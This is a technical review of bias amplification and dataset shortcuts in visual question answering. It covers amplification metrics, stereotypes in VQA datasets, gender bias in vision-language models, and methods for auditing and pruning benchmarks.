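A model that counts two ears on a four-eared rabbit has learned what is usual in its training data, and it may give the usual answer even more often than the data did. Suppose 60% of the training answers to one type of question are "yes". A model has learned this skew if its answers depend on it, for example if it leans towards "yes" whenever the picture is unclear. It has amplified the skew if it answers "yes" to more than 60% of new questions whose correct answers have the same 60/40 split. Answering "yes" exactly 60% of the time doesn't show that a model has learned or amplified the skew, because a model that answered every question correctly from the picture would do the same.

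The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) applies the same definition to groups of people. A model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in its training data.

Measuring amplification requires both the answers in the training data and the answers of a model trained on that data. The identification test doesn't involve a VQA model, so it doesn't show whether a model learns or amplifies the skews in the data.

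### Why the most accurate guess can amplify a skew

A model can amplify a skew because doing so gives it the most correct answers. Take 100 questions, 60 with the correct answer "yes" and 40 with "no". Suppose the evidence in the image points to the correct answer 55% of the time in one case and 70% of the time in another.

| Correct answer | Image points to | Questions at 55% reliability | Questions at 70% reliability |
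|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 33 | 42 |
| Yes | No | 27 | 18 |
| No | Yes | 18 | 12 |
| No | No | 22 | 28 |

When the image is 55% reliable, it points to "no" for 27 + 22 = 49 questions, but "yes" is correct for 27 of those 49. The best guess is therefore "yes" whatever the image shows. Always answering "yes" gets 60 questions right, while following the image gets 33 + 22 = 55. A model that always makes the best guess answers "yes" to every question, although "yes" is correct for only 60% of them.

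At 70% reliability, the image points to "no" for 18 + 28 = 46 questions, and "no" is correct for 28 of them. The best strategy is now to follow the image, which gets 42 + 28 = 70 questions right. The model answers "yes" 42 + 12 = 54 times, so it no longer amplifies the skew. If the image is right a share *r* of the time, answering "no" when it points to "no" is better than answering "yes" only if 40 × *r* is more than 60 × (1 − *r*), so *r* must be above 60%.

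The evidence in an image varies in strength, so a model can follow it when it is strong and give the majority answer when it is weak. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the case where the evidence for each answer follows a bell curve. If the answers are split 60/40 and the evidence alone would give the right answer 55% of the time, the formula predicts that the model will give the majority answer 95% of the time. That share falls to 67% when the evidence alone is right 70% of the time, and to 62% when it is right 84% of the time. Amplification therefore shrinks gradually as the evidence improves. In a real diabetes dataset where 66% of the people had the same label, the paper's classifier gave that label to about 74%.

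Removing this kind of amplification lowers accuracy. In the 55% example, a model that had to answer "yes" exactly 60 times could get only about 56 questions right instead of 60.

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that brings no benefit. When training examples are scarce, gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to overweight features that are only slightly informative. If more of these features point to one answer than to the other, the model gives that answer too often, even if both are equally common in the data. In a network that labelled faces as "attractive" or not, removing such features eliminated 95% of the excess, and their method did not reduce accuracy.

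Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, planted skews in a simple image task and found amplification mainly when an example's group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to predict. This is often the case in VQA. For example, the question "What is the man holding?" states the person's gender, while the object may be small or blurred in the image.

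### Measuring amplification from counts

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first widely used score. They tested a model that names the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For two genders, their score works like this:

1. For each activity, find the men's and the women's share of the training pictures that show it.
2. Keep the gender whose share is above one half.
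3. Find the same gender's share in the model's predictions for new pictures, and subtract the training share.
4. Average the differences over all activities.

Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training data and 84% in the model's predictions, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification over 212 activities was 0.050, and it was 0.072 for activities where one gender's share in the training data was above 0.7.

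*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) shows that the score can go wrong when a dataset has many more men than women. The table uses the counts from one of the paper's invented examples, relabelled here as questions about what a person is doing.

| Person in the question | Questions | Correct answer is "cooking" | Model answers "cooking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 90 | 30 | 0 |
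| Woman | 30 | 20 | 30 |

In the data, a third of the men and two thirds of the women are cooking. The model answers "cooking" for all of the women and none of the men, which exaggerates the link between women and cooking as much as possible. The original score nevertheless indicates a large reduction in bias. It links cooking with men because they are the subject of 30 of the 50 questions with the correct answer "cooking", a share of 0.60. Men's share of the model's "cooking" answers is 0, so the score is 0 − 0.60 = −0.60.

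Wang and Russakovsky's directional score compares rates within each group instead:

score = average over groups and answers of s × (model's rate − data's rate)

The rate is the share of a group's questions that have the answer. The sign s is +1 if the group and the answer occur together more often than they would by chance, and −1 if they do not. In the example, men and cooking would occur together by chance in 90/120 × 50/120 = 31% of the questions, but they occur together in only 30/120 = 25%, so s is −1 for men. The same calculation gives +1 for women.

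- Men: −1 × (0 − 1/3) = 1/3
- Women: +1 × (1 − 2/3) = 1/3

The average is 1/3, which correctly indicates amplification. The error also occurs in real data. In COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the original score links ovens with men. But men make up about 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens are in fact linked with women. Zhao and colleagues' model strengthened that link, but the original score recorded this as a reduction in bias.

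The directional score also separates two kinds of error. A person's gender may influence the model's answer about the activity, or the activity may influence its answer about the gender. In VQA, the first could affect "What is the man doing?" and the second "Is this a man or a woman?" Zhao and colleagues found that men's share of keyboard pictures rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky traced this increase to the gender predictions. The model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men, but it labelled too many people with keyboards as men.

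Another test used COCO pictures with the people masked. The original score rose from 0.010 to 0.019, suggesting that hiding people made the model more biased. According to the directional scores, gender now had less influence on the predicted objects, but the objects had more influence on the predicted gender, because the model had little other evidence of gender.

Small technical choices can greatly change these results. Zhao and colleagues' model predicted "man" for 75.6% of COCO pictures, when 71.2% showed men. Adjusting the cut-off for predicting "man" to match the true share lowered the original score from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which constrains the gender ratio for each object across the whole test set, had lowered it only to 0.021. Scores also vary between training runs of the same model, so Wang and Russakovsky recommend confidence intervals.

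A classifier like the one in the identification test can measure amplification if it is trained on a different task. LIC, a measure for image captions, compares a classifier trained to guess a person's gender from human captions with one trained to guess it from a model's captions. If the second classifier does better, the model's captions carry more gender information than the human ones. But *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) points to evidence that LIC scores can be inconsistent across the language models used to turn captions into numbers.

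### Stereotypes in five VQA datasets

VQA datasets contain many skews that a model could amplify. In their 2022 study of five datasets, Hirota and colleagues counted the questions about men and about women and compared the answers.

In VQA v2, "skateboarding" was the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. There were about twice as many questions about men, so they adjusted for this:

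score = men's count / (men's count + r × women's count)

Here r is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women, which is 2.05 for VQA v2. A score of 0.5 means no skew, and "skateboarding" scores 835 / (835 + 2.05 × 60) = 0.87. The answers most strongly linked with men were mostly sports. The top 20 for women included "wine", "knife" and "cake", but no sports. In OK-VQA, questions about science, vehicles and sport leaned towards men, and those about cooking, weather and geography towards women.

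To study race, they looked for questions containing the word "race" or "ethnicity". They found 799 in VQA v2, 619 in Visual Genome, 85 in a random fifth of GQA, 74 in Visual7W and 30 in OK-VQA. Some were about horse races, so they discarded the answer "horse" before counting. In VQA v2, "White" or "Caucasian" was the answer about 3.45 times as often as "Black" or "African". The outdated term "Oriental" appeared 23 times.

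They also read more than 300 examples from each dataset. Stereotyped examples were common in VQA v2 and OK-VQA, where one person wrote the question and others answered it, and also appeared in Visual Genome. For instance, the accepted answers to "What are these women talking about?" included "men", "hair" and "shopping". They found none in GQA, whose questions were generated by a program, or in Visual7W, whose creators removed questions that could not be answered from the image. Many of the stereotypes therefore seem to come from annotators guessing when the image did not show the answer.

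Hirota and colleagues consider manual removal of harmful examples ideal but expensive for large datasets. They suggest three cheaper measures: a model that flags unanswerable questions, ethical instructions for annotators, and a website where users can report problems. They would also discourage questions about race, because the answer can rarely be determined from appearance. They are more cautious about balancing the answers for men and women, since nobody knows the true proportions of men and women in activities like snowboarding, and a model could still amplify any remaining skew.

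They did not train any models, so their results show only what a model could learn from the data. Other researchers have applied the directional score to models trained on VQA v2, where the training data is known. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) measured gender bias in LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP before and after fine-tuning. How much a model amplified bias after pretraining did not predict how much it did after fine-tuning. An extra round of pretraining on captions with gender-neutral words, such as "person" for "woman", reduced the differences in VQA accuracy between groups for most of the models.

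Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built VQA models on 29 versions of CLIP and also found no consistent link between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished model. They attribute this to the versions becoming more alike once researchers adapt them to work with the same language model. They measured bias in the finished models by differences in accuracy between groups and by the directional score. For the directional score, they removed yes/no and number answers and kept only the 50 most common of the rest.

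### Social bias in current models

Recent tests of vision-language models mostly measure whether the models' output is skewed. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated 60 pictures of workers of ambiguous gender for each of 15 occupations. They asked four open models to describe what the person was doing. Three used gender-neutral words almost every time, and the fourth, LLaVA, sometimes assigned a gender, usually male. The researchers then asked each model, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The table shows how often each model answered "male".

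| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

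None of the models was more likely to answer "female" for a hairdresser than for a pilot, and the two Qwen models were much less likely to. The output is clearly skewed, but the comparison is with US employment, not the training data. If the models had exaggerated the real gender split in each occupation, they would have answered "female" for nearly every hairdresser. A general excess of men in the training pictures could explain the results, because a model with no useful evidence scores best by always giving the majority answer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also found that for some occupations, such as babysitter, the models' internal representations of the pictures leaned female although the answer was "male", so the models had not simply failed to associate the work with women.

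Questions like these work less well on models with strong safety training, which often refuse to answer, leaving too few answers to compare groups reliably. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Hirota, Boone and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 prompts from each of four existing bias benchmarks. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the prompts, depending on the benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%. Open models such as Qwen2.5-VL-32B also refused many.

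They instead attached a face photograph, introduced it as the user's own, and asked for something unrelated to it. One task was to write a story about an imaginary person, and another was to answer multiple-choice exam questions. None of the models refused. An unbiased model should give its characters the same range of jobs whoever the user is, and answer exam questions equally well. The score is the total variation distance from equal treatment, multiplied by 100, so 0 means no difference between groups. The table shows six of the 20 models.

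| Model | Story, gender | Story, race | Exam, gender | Exam, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27B | 21.6 | 23.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 35.1 | 23.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.0 | 26.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

All the models wrote different stories for different users, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. Proprietary models generally had lower bias scores than open ones, though Gemma3-27B did better than GPT-4o on gender. The differences in exam accuracy were small. Even an unbiased model would score slightly above 0, because the groups' results differ by chance, so the lowest bias scores on the exams may not indicate bias. The test measures skew rather than amplification, because its baseline is equal treatment, not the proportions in the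 training data.

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, compared models' VQA accuracy on 2,112 questions from GQA, half about pictures of men and half about pictures of women, with words such as "man" replaced by "person". The error rate on pictures of men was 6.4 points higher than on pictures of women for Phi-3.5-vision, 1.6 points higher for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.3 points lower for MiniCPM-o 2.6. When the models instead had to choose "his" or "her" for people at work, MiniCPM-o's error rate was 27.5 points lower for men. A model's bias in one task therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

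### The missing baseline

Amplification is a comparison with training data, and most makers of current vision-language models do not publish theirs. Researchers can substitute another baseline, but the choice can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky tested this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, by measuring how strongly an occupation influenced its choice of pronoun. They changed only the baseline, and tried four:

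| Baseline | Amplification score |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally common | 0.137 |
| "He", "she" and "they" equally common | 0.091 |
| Pronouns and occupations in Wikipedia, part of the model's training data | 0.037 |
| US employment figures | −0.125 |

The model amplified bias relative to equality but reduced it relative to employment. Only the Wikipedia baseline comes close to measuring what the model did with its training data. The result also depends on the baseline for the pictures of hairdressers, where the models' answers are strongly skewed towards men relative to equality but run against the skew in US employment.

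Measuring amplification requires labels for the people in the training data as well as access to the data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions. The classifiers labelled about 42% as men, 35% as women, and the rest as unclear or mixed. For each of more than 2,000 social categories, such as "sailor", they compared the gender balance of the matching images with the bias of models trained on this or similar data. The balance in the data explained 57–71% of the variation in one CLIP model's bias, depending on the test images, and about 64% for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

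These percentages show that models learn much of their gender bias from their data, but do not measure amplification. If a model exactly doubled every skew in its data, the data would still predict its bias perfectly. Girrbach and colleagues say amplification may account for part of the bias that the data did not explain. Their results also do not carry over directly to VQA, since Ramos and colleagues found no consistent link between CLIP's bias and the bias of VQA models built on it.

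Researchers can do without the original data by adding a skew of known size themselves. Xiang and colleagues put up to eight worked examples in the prompt, showing either only men or only women. In the pronoun task, eight examples of women changed MiniCPM-o's error gap from 27.5 points in favour of men to 27.2 points in favour of women. The examples had no such effect on VQA, and Xiang and colleagues conclude that examples matter only when the output contains gendered words. But their VQA measure counts errors, so it would not detect if the model gave more stereotyped wrong answers for both groups without making more mistakes overall.

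A prompt whose examples all show one gender also cannot reveal amplification, because the model's answers cannot be more skewed than the examples. A prompt with six examples of one gender and four of the other could reveal it, because the answers could be more skewed than 60/40.

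## Removing shortcuts when a dataset is built or audited

Dataset makers can remove many skews and shortcuts before any model learns them. In multiple-choice VQA, the decoys are the natural place to start, because they alone were enough to identify the dataset of origin 95.8% of the time.

### Decoys that fit the question or the image

Chao, Hu and Sha (2017), in *Being Negative but Constructively*, trained a simple network to answer Visual7W questions with parts of each example hidden. They also tested people on 1,000 of the examples.

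| What the model or person saw | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | not tested |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 36.4% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 75.3% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 88.4% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The network got more than half the questions right from the four options alone. Crowd workers had invented Visual7W's decoys, and about a third of the decoys in the training data are phrases that are never the correct answer to any training question. A model can learn to reject those on sight. Chao and colleagues showed this with a rule that needs no neural network:

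score of an option = C / (C + D/3)

C is the number of times the phrase is a correct answer in the training data, and D is the number of times it is a decoy. Dividing D by 3 accounts for the three decoys in every question. A phrase that is only a decoy scores 0, and one that never appears as either scores 0.5. The average correct answer has a C of 3.6 and a D of 7.2, so it scores 0.6. Picking the option with the highest score gets 48.7% of the test questions right without using the question or the image.

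Chao and colleagues drew up three rules for decoys:

- Neutrality: a phrase should be as likely to appear as a correct answer as its use as a decoy would suggest, so that the options alone reveal nothing.
- Question-only unresolvable: the decoys should be plausible answers to the question, so that a model needs the image to reject them.
- Image-only unresolvable: the decoys should fit the image, for example by naming something in it, so that a model needs the question to reject them.

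One decoy can rarely fit both the question and the image, because an answer that does is usually correct. If the question is "What vehicle is pictured?" and the photograph shows only a train, "train" is the only answer that fits both. Chao and colleagues therefore gave each question a mixture of decoys, which a program chose in three steps:

1. Find the questions with the most similar wording, judged by their averaged word vectors, and collect their correct answers.
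2. Collect the correct answers to other questions about the same image.
3. Discard candidates that contain the correct answer or form part of it, such as "daytime" for "during the daytime". Also discard those that are too close in meaning according to WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree of concepts. Keep three decoys from each collection.

Every decoy is then a correct answer somewhere else in the dataset, which satisfies the neutrality requirement. This procedure also supplied the new decoys that reduced the losses from direct transfer between Visual7W and VQA−. The next table shows its effect on Visual7W.

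| What the model saw | Original decoys | From similar questions | From the same image | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 52.9% | 34.1% | 27.0% | 17.7% |
| Question and options | 58.2% | 40.7% | 84.1% | 37.8% |
| Image and options | 62.4% | 55.0% | 27.3% | 23.6% |
| Image, question and options | 65.7% | 57.6% | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% |

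The blind model, which saw the question and options but not the image, had its score fall from 58.2% to 37.8%. Part of that drop comes from having seven options instead of four. When the decoys come only from similar questions, there are still four options, but the score falls to 40.7%.

Decoys from the same image do almost nothing to stop a blind model. When they were the only decoys, it scored 84.1%, the same as the model given the image, because an answer to another question about the image seldom fits the one asked. They help against a model that ignores the question, whose score fell from 62.4% to 23.6% when both kinds of decoy were used.

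Neutrality alone is not enough either. Chao and colleagues added six random decoys to each question, drawn according to how often each phrase is a correct answer. A model that saw only the options then scored 11.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, but the blind model still scored 50.3% because the random decoys rarely suited the question.

On VQA v1, the new decoys lowered the blind score only from 58.0% to 54.4%. Many of its questions have a yes/no answer, which leaves only one sensible decoy, the opposite answer. With the yes/no questions removed, the new decoys lowered the blind score from 45.8% to 38.2%, even though cutting the options from 18 to 7 had made guessing easier.

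Automatic decoys can also be correct by accident. People scored 84.1% on Visual7W with the new decoys, down from 88.4% with the old ones. Chao and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger number of options, but they also found ambiguous decoys. WordNet gives "lady" and "woman" a similarity of only 0.632, below the 0.9 cut-off, so the program can offer one as a wrong answer when the other is right. Lowering the cut-off would not help much, because "cat" and "dog" score 0.857, so the program would discard that good decoy before it excluded "lady" and "woman".

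### Training on the test set to find its patterns

Rules for decoys do not help with numerical answers, or with patterns that nobody thought to look for. The usual check is to run an existing model blind, but that reveals only what the model can already answer. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose measuring what a model could learn from the test itself. Their Test-set Stress-Test works like this:

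1. Divide the test questions at random into five equal groups, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
3. Score it on the remaining fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, the score depends on how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the held-out one.

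Each question now has a score from a model that did not train on it, and the benchmark's score is the average of these. Brown and colleagues subtract the same model's zero-shot score, from before fine-tuning, to measure what it learned from the other test questions. Doing this for each question separates those the model could already answer from those it answers only after fine-tuning on other test questions.

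They ran this on several benchmarks. VSI-Bench has questions about sizes, distances and layouts in videos of indoor scenes, and CV-Bench has questions about counts, depth and positions in images. Programs generated the questions for both from templates. VideoMME has questions about videos, and MMMU has college-level questions in subjects from medicine to art.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain | GPT-4o without the image |
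|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not tested |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The gain on CV-Bench is uncertain, since it ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the run.

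The large gains have identifiable causes. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2". Among CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer, books are the answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and bookcases are the answer in none of the 42 that mention them. VSI-Bench also asks for the length of an object's longest side, and its dishwashers average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm.

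A faster version of the test replaces the language model with a random forest, a set of decision trees that use simple hand-made features. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. For the questions about object size, nearly all the weight was on the typical size of that kind of object in the other folds, so a designer can see exactly what to change.

Questions that share a scene could inflate the score, as in the identification test. Keeping each scene in one fold reduced the language model's gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned applies across scenes.

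MMStar's makers had filtered its questions with blind language models, so a blind score near the 25% expected from guessing is almost guaranteed. The multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench have a similar zero-shot score of 25.5, but in the new test, training on the other folds raised it by 13.6 points, compared with 5.4 for MMStar. MMStar therefore also does well on a check that its makers had not used to select the questions. The fingerprint that Suzuki and Ozawa's classifier detected in MMStar seems to help little in answering the questions.

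On MMMU, by contrast, fine-tuning hardly changed Qwen2-7B's score, but GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the image, probably because of knowledge from pretraining. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites an MMMU question that asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate. The picture shows only the general structure of an amino acid, and anyone who knows biochemistry can answer "the Krebs cycle" without it. Brown and colleagues also found that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model inside a vision-language model, while those on VSI-Bench stay flat.

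The evidence that MMMU lacks learnable patterns is weaker than it appears from the −0.7. Qwen2-7B gained 5.4 points there in ordinary accuracy. The test also included only 847 multiple-choice questions from MMMU, which left fewer than 700 for training in each round, and a stronger model or more data might reveal more. GPT-4o's blind score is probably out of date, because Brown and colleagues tested the August 2024 version and newer models have more knowledge.

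### Pruning questions, and what it costs

A designer can use the scores for individual questions to decide which ones to delete. Brown and colleagues adapt an earlier filtering method into a loop:

1. Score every question with the Stress-Test.
2. Delete a batch of those with the highest scores.
3. Score the rest again, because deletions change the patterns. If many questions with the answer "2" go, for example, "3" may become the safest guess.
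4. Stop at a fixed number of deletions, or when no remaining score is above a chosen limit.

Iterative pruning will almost certainly lower a blind model's score, since it deletes the questions that such a model answers best. The gap between a model's scores with and without vision is a better measure. Brown and colleagues also compare each pruned set with sets from which they deleted the same number of questions at random.

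They made their debiased version of VSI-Bench with filters written by hand for each type of question, rather than with the loop. One filter, for example, targets objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54.0%). The table shows the scores of LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video as input, before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 new questions from the same templates.

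| Model | Original, with video | Original, blind | Gap | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 | 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Filtering widened the gap between the fine-tuned model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. On the original questions, fine-tuning had raised the blind score by 18.8 points and the score with video by 20.4, so nearly all the apparent progress was possible without the video. On the debiased questions, the gains were 11.7 and 17.4 points, so the filters weakened the shortcuts but left a substantial part of them.

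The benefit also depends on the model. The gap widened by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning that had the highest blind score on the original questions. For five models with lower blind scores, it changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. These models had probably learned fewer of the shortcuts, so removing them had less effect.

The automatic loop did worse than the hand-written filters. At the same deletion rate, applied separately to each type of question, it produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points. A run that deleted 19.5% of the questions without separating the types left the gap at 12.4, about the same as random deletion. On MMMU, where the Stress-Test had found little to remove, deleting 100 of the 900 questions moved the gap from 6.7 to 7.5, within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that came from deleting 100 at random.

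Pruning also changed what VSI-Bench measures, as this selection of question types shows.

| Question type | Original | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative direction, easy | 217 | 212 | 2.3% |
| Relative direction, medium | 378 | 54 | 85.7% |
| Relative direction, hard | 373 | 116 | 68.9% |
| Object size | 953 | 353 | 63.0% |
| Room size | 288 | 200 | 30.6% |
| All ten types | 5,130 | 2,362 | 54.0% |

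Easy questions about direction grew from 4% of the benchmark to 9%, and only 54 of medium difficulty remain. A model that gets half of those 54 right has a standard error of about 7 points, so moderate differences between models are hard to distinguish from chance. For this reason, Brown and colleagues release the debiased set as a separate benchmark rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench.

The filters may also have introduced a new skew. If they remove objects of ordinary size, the remaining objects are more often unusual in size, and a model could score better by guessing an atypical size. Methods for VQA-CP exploited the same kind of reversal. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that pruning can create new answer patterns, but they did not rerun the Stress-Test on the debiased set.

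Different auditing models also flag different questions. The language model's ranking removed 200 questions from VSI-Bench, and 68 of them were among the 1,000 that the random forest's ranking removed. Two unrelated lists would share about 39. Replacing Qwen2-7B with another language model, LLaMA-3-8B, changed about 40% of the 1,000 most suspicious questions. A high score is therefore a reason for a person to review a question, but not enough to justify deleting it automatically.

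### Diagnosing each question

Zhang and colleagues sort questions by the evidence needed to answer them. Their four categories correspond closely to the rules that Chao and colleagues wrote for decoys in 2017:

- Textual-dominant: the question and options are enough. Asked for the colour of a sidewalk, a person can choose "gray" without looking.
- Visual-dominant: the image and options are enough. If the options are four kinds of footwear and the man in the picture wears black boots, nobody needs to read the question.
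- Redundant: either is enough. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming beside a map with Wyoming highlighted.
- Synergistic: only the two together are enough, as with "the chair next to the blue couch" in a room full of coloured furniture.

Only synergistic questions satisfy both the question-only and the image-only rule. To find them, Zhang and colleagues ran 14 vision-language models on each question in four conditions: with everything, without the question, without the image, and with only the options. They then fitted an item response model, a technique from the statistics of exams that estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty of each question. It gives the probability that an average model answers correctly in each condition, from which they calculate four scores:

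- redundant = min(p_image, p_text) − p_options
- visual-dominant = p_image − max(p_text, p_options)
- textual-dominant = p_text − max(p_image, p_options)
- synergistic = p_all − max(p_image, p_text)

Each question goes in the category with the highest score. Suppose the probabilities for the sidewalk question are 0.9 with everything, 0.8 with the text, 0.4 with the image and 0.3 with the options alone. The scores are then 0.1 for redundant, −0.4 for visual-dominant, 0.4 for textual-dominant and 0.1 for synergistic, so the question is textual-dominant. During fitting, Zhang and colleagues also pull the result towards a separate estimate based on the question's content, so that the result depends less on the choice of models.

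They checked the method against human labels for 3,000 questions, 1,000 each from MMMU, ScienceQA (school science) and SEED-Bench (general images). Five people answered each question using only the image and options, and five using only the question and options. If at least three of the five were right, the evidence they saw counted as sufficient. The method agreed with the human label for 61.3% of the questions, compared with 25% for random labels and 55.8% for the best earlier method.

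An error rate of almost 40% is too high to justify deleting questions without review. Some of the errors may be in the human labels, because people can guess the right answer. Some ScienceQA questions have only two options, and if five people guessed on one of these, at least three would be right half the time. With four options, this would happen about 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that a question can also wrongly appear to need both image and text when models read molecular diagrams badly.

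### Questions about several images

A question about several images can have a shortcut that a blind test would miss, because the model may need only one of the images. For example, one question pairs photographs of Marina Bay Sands and the Merlion and asks where they were taken. Either photograph is enough to answer "Singapore". In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited 32,688 questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that 21.2% need only one image and another 3.0% need only the text.

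For their audit, Cho and colleagues first had four open models try to answer each question from one image at a time. They set aside the questions that all four got right from the same image however the options were ordered. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol then examined the remaining questions independently. Each answered from the text alone and again with the images, and named any single image that was enough to answer the question. A person settled disagreements. After corrections, the four open models checked the surviving questions again. The 24.2% excludes questions whose purpose is to find the right image or page.

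The share was 2.4% for MMSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions, and 55.8% for MaRVL, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. Four experts had checked every question in MuirBench, but its share was still 27.8%. The audit also found that 6.0% of all the questions were ambiguous or unanswerable, 2.1% had a wrong label or a scoring error, and 0.5% were duplicates.

Because models did most of the auditing, Cho and colleagues checked their verdicts in two ways. On a sample of 1,000 questions, human reviewers agreed with the audit 82.6% of the time and with each other 82.3% of the time. They also tested 23 open models with all the images, with one image and the others greyed out, and with every image greyed out, then calculated

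recovery = (accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

Recovery is the share of a model's gain from seeing all the images that it gets from seeing just one. A model that scores 30% with no images, 61% with one and 70% with all has a recovery of 31/40, or about 0.78. The median recovery was also about 0.78 for questions the audit had removed because one image or the text was enough to answer them, and 0.18 for questions it had kept.

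Cho and colleagues also rewrote questions, which keeps images that pruning would remove. One original question compared the lettering on two theatre signs and had two defensible answers. Its replacement asks which sign panel goes with which building. The correct option pairs a purple panel with light stone and a dark-blue panel with red brick, and one wrong option swaps the walls. Claude Fable 5 wrote the new versions so that every option combines evidence from different images, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked that only one option was correct. People answered 94% of the rewritten questions correctly and judged that 98% needed more than one image. After further removals, 1,406 rewritten questions were included in the final set of 18,696. Because one model wrote them all, their options may share patterns of phrasing, which the Stress-Test could be used to check for.

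### A checklist for dataset builders

1. Take decoys from the correct answers to other questions, some from similar questions and some from the same image. On Visual7W, this lowered the score from the options alone from 52.9% to 17.7%.
2. Ask people to answer a sample with everything visible, to catch decoys that are also correct, such as "lady" for "woman".
3. Run strong models without any images and, if a question has several, with one at a time. Newer and larger models are the better test, because they know more.
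4. Run the Stress-Test, with all the questions about one scene in the same fold. A blind score of about 25 did not distinguish VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions from MMStar.
5. Look for the cause of each pattern, and rewrite questions or vary the answers before deleting anything.
6. If deletion is necessary, compare it with random deletion and publish the number of questions of each type before and after.
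7. Run the Stress-Test again on the finished set. Fine-tuning still raised the blind score on the debiased VSI-Bench by 11.7 points.

Pruning can only remove questions. If every dishwasher in the source videos is about 90 cm long, deleting the dishwasher questions removes the shortcut but leaves no questions about dishwashers, and only new videos can supply dishwashers of unusual lengths. Pruning a test set also leaves the training data unchanged, so a model can still learn that the answer to a counting question is usually "2" and apply that habit elsewhere.

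A text-only audit also cannot find a shortcut that depends on recognising what is in the image. Finding one requires images that change the answer to a question, such as the four-eared rabbit or the balanced pairs in VQA v2.
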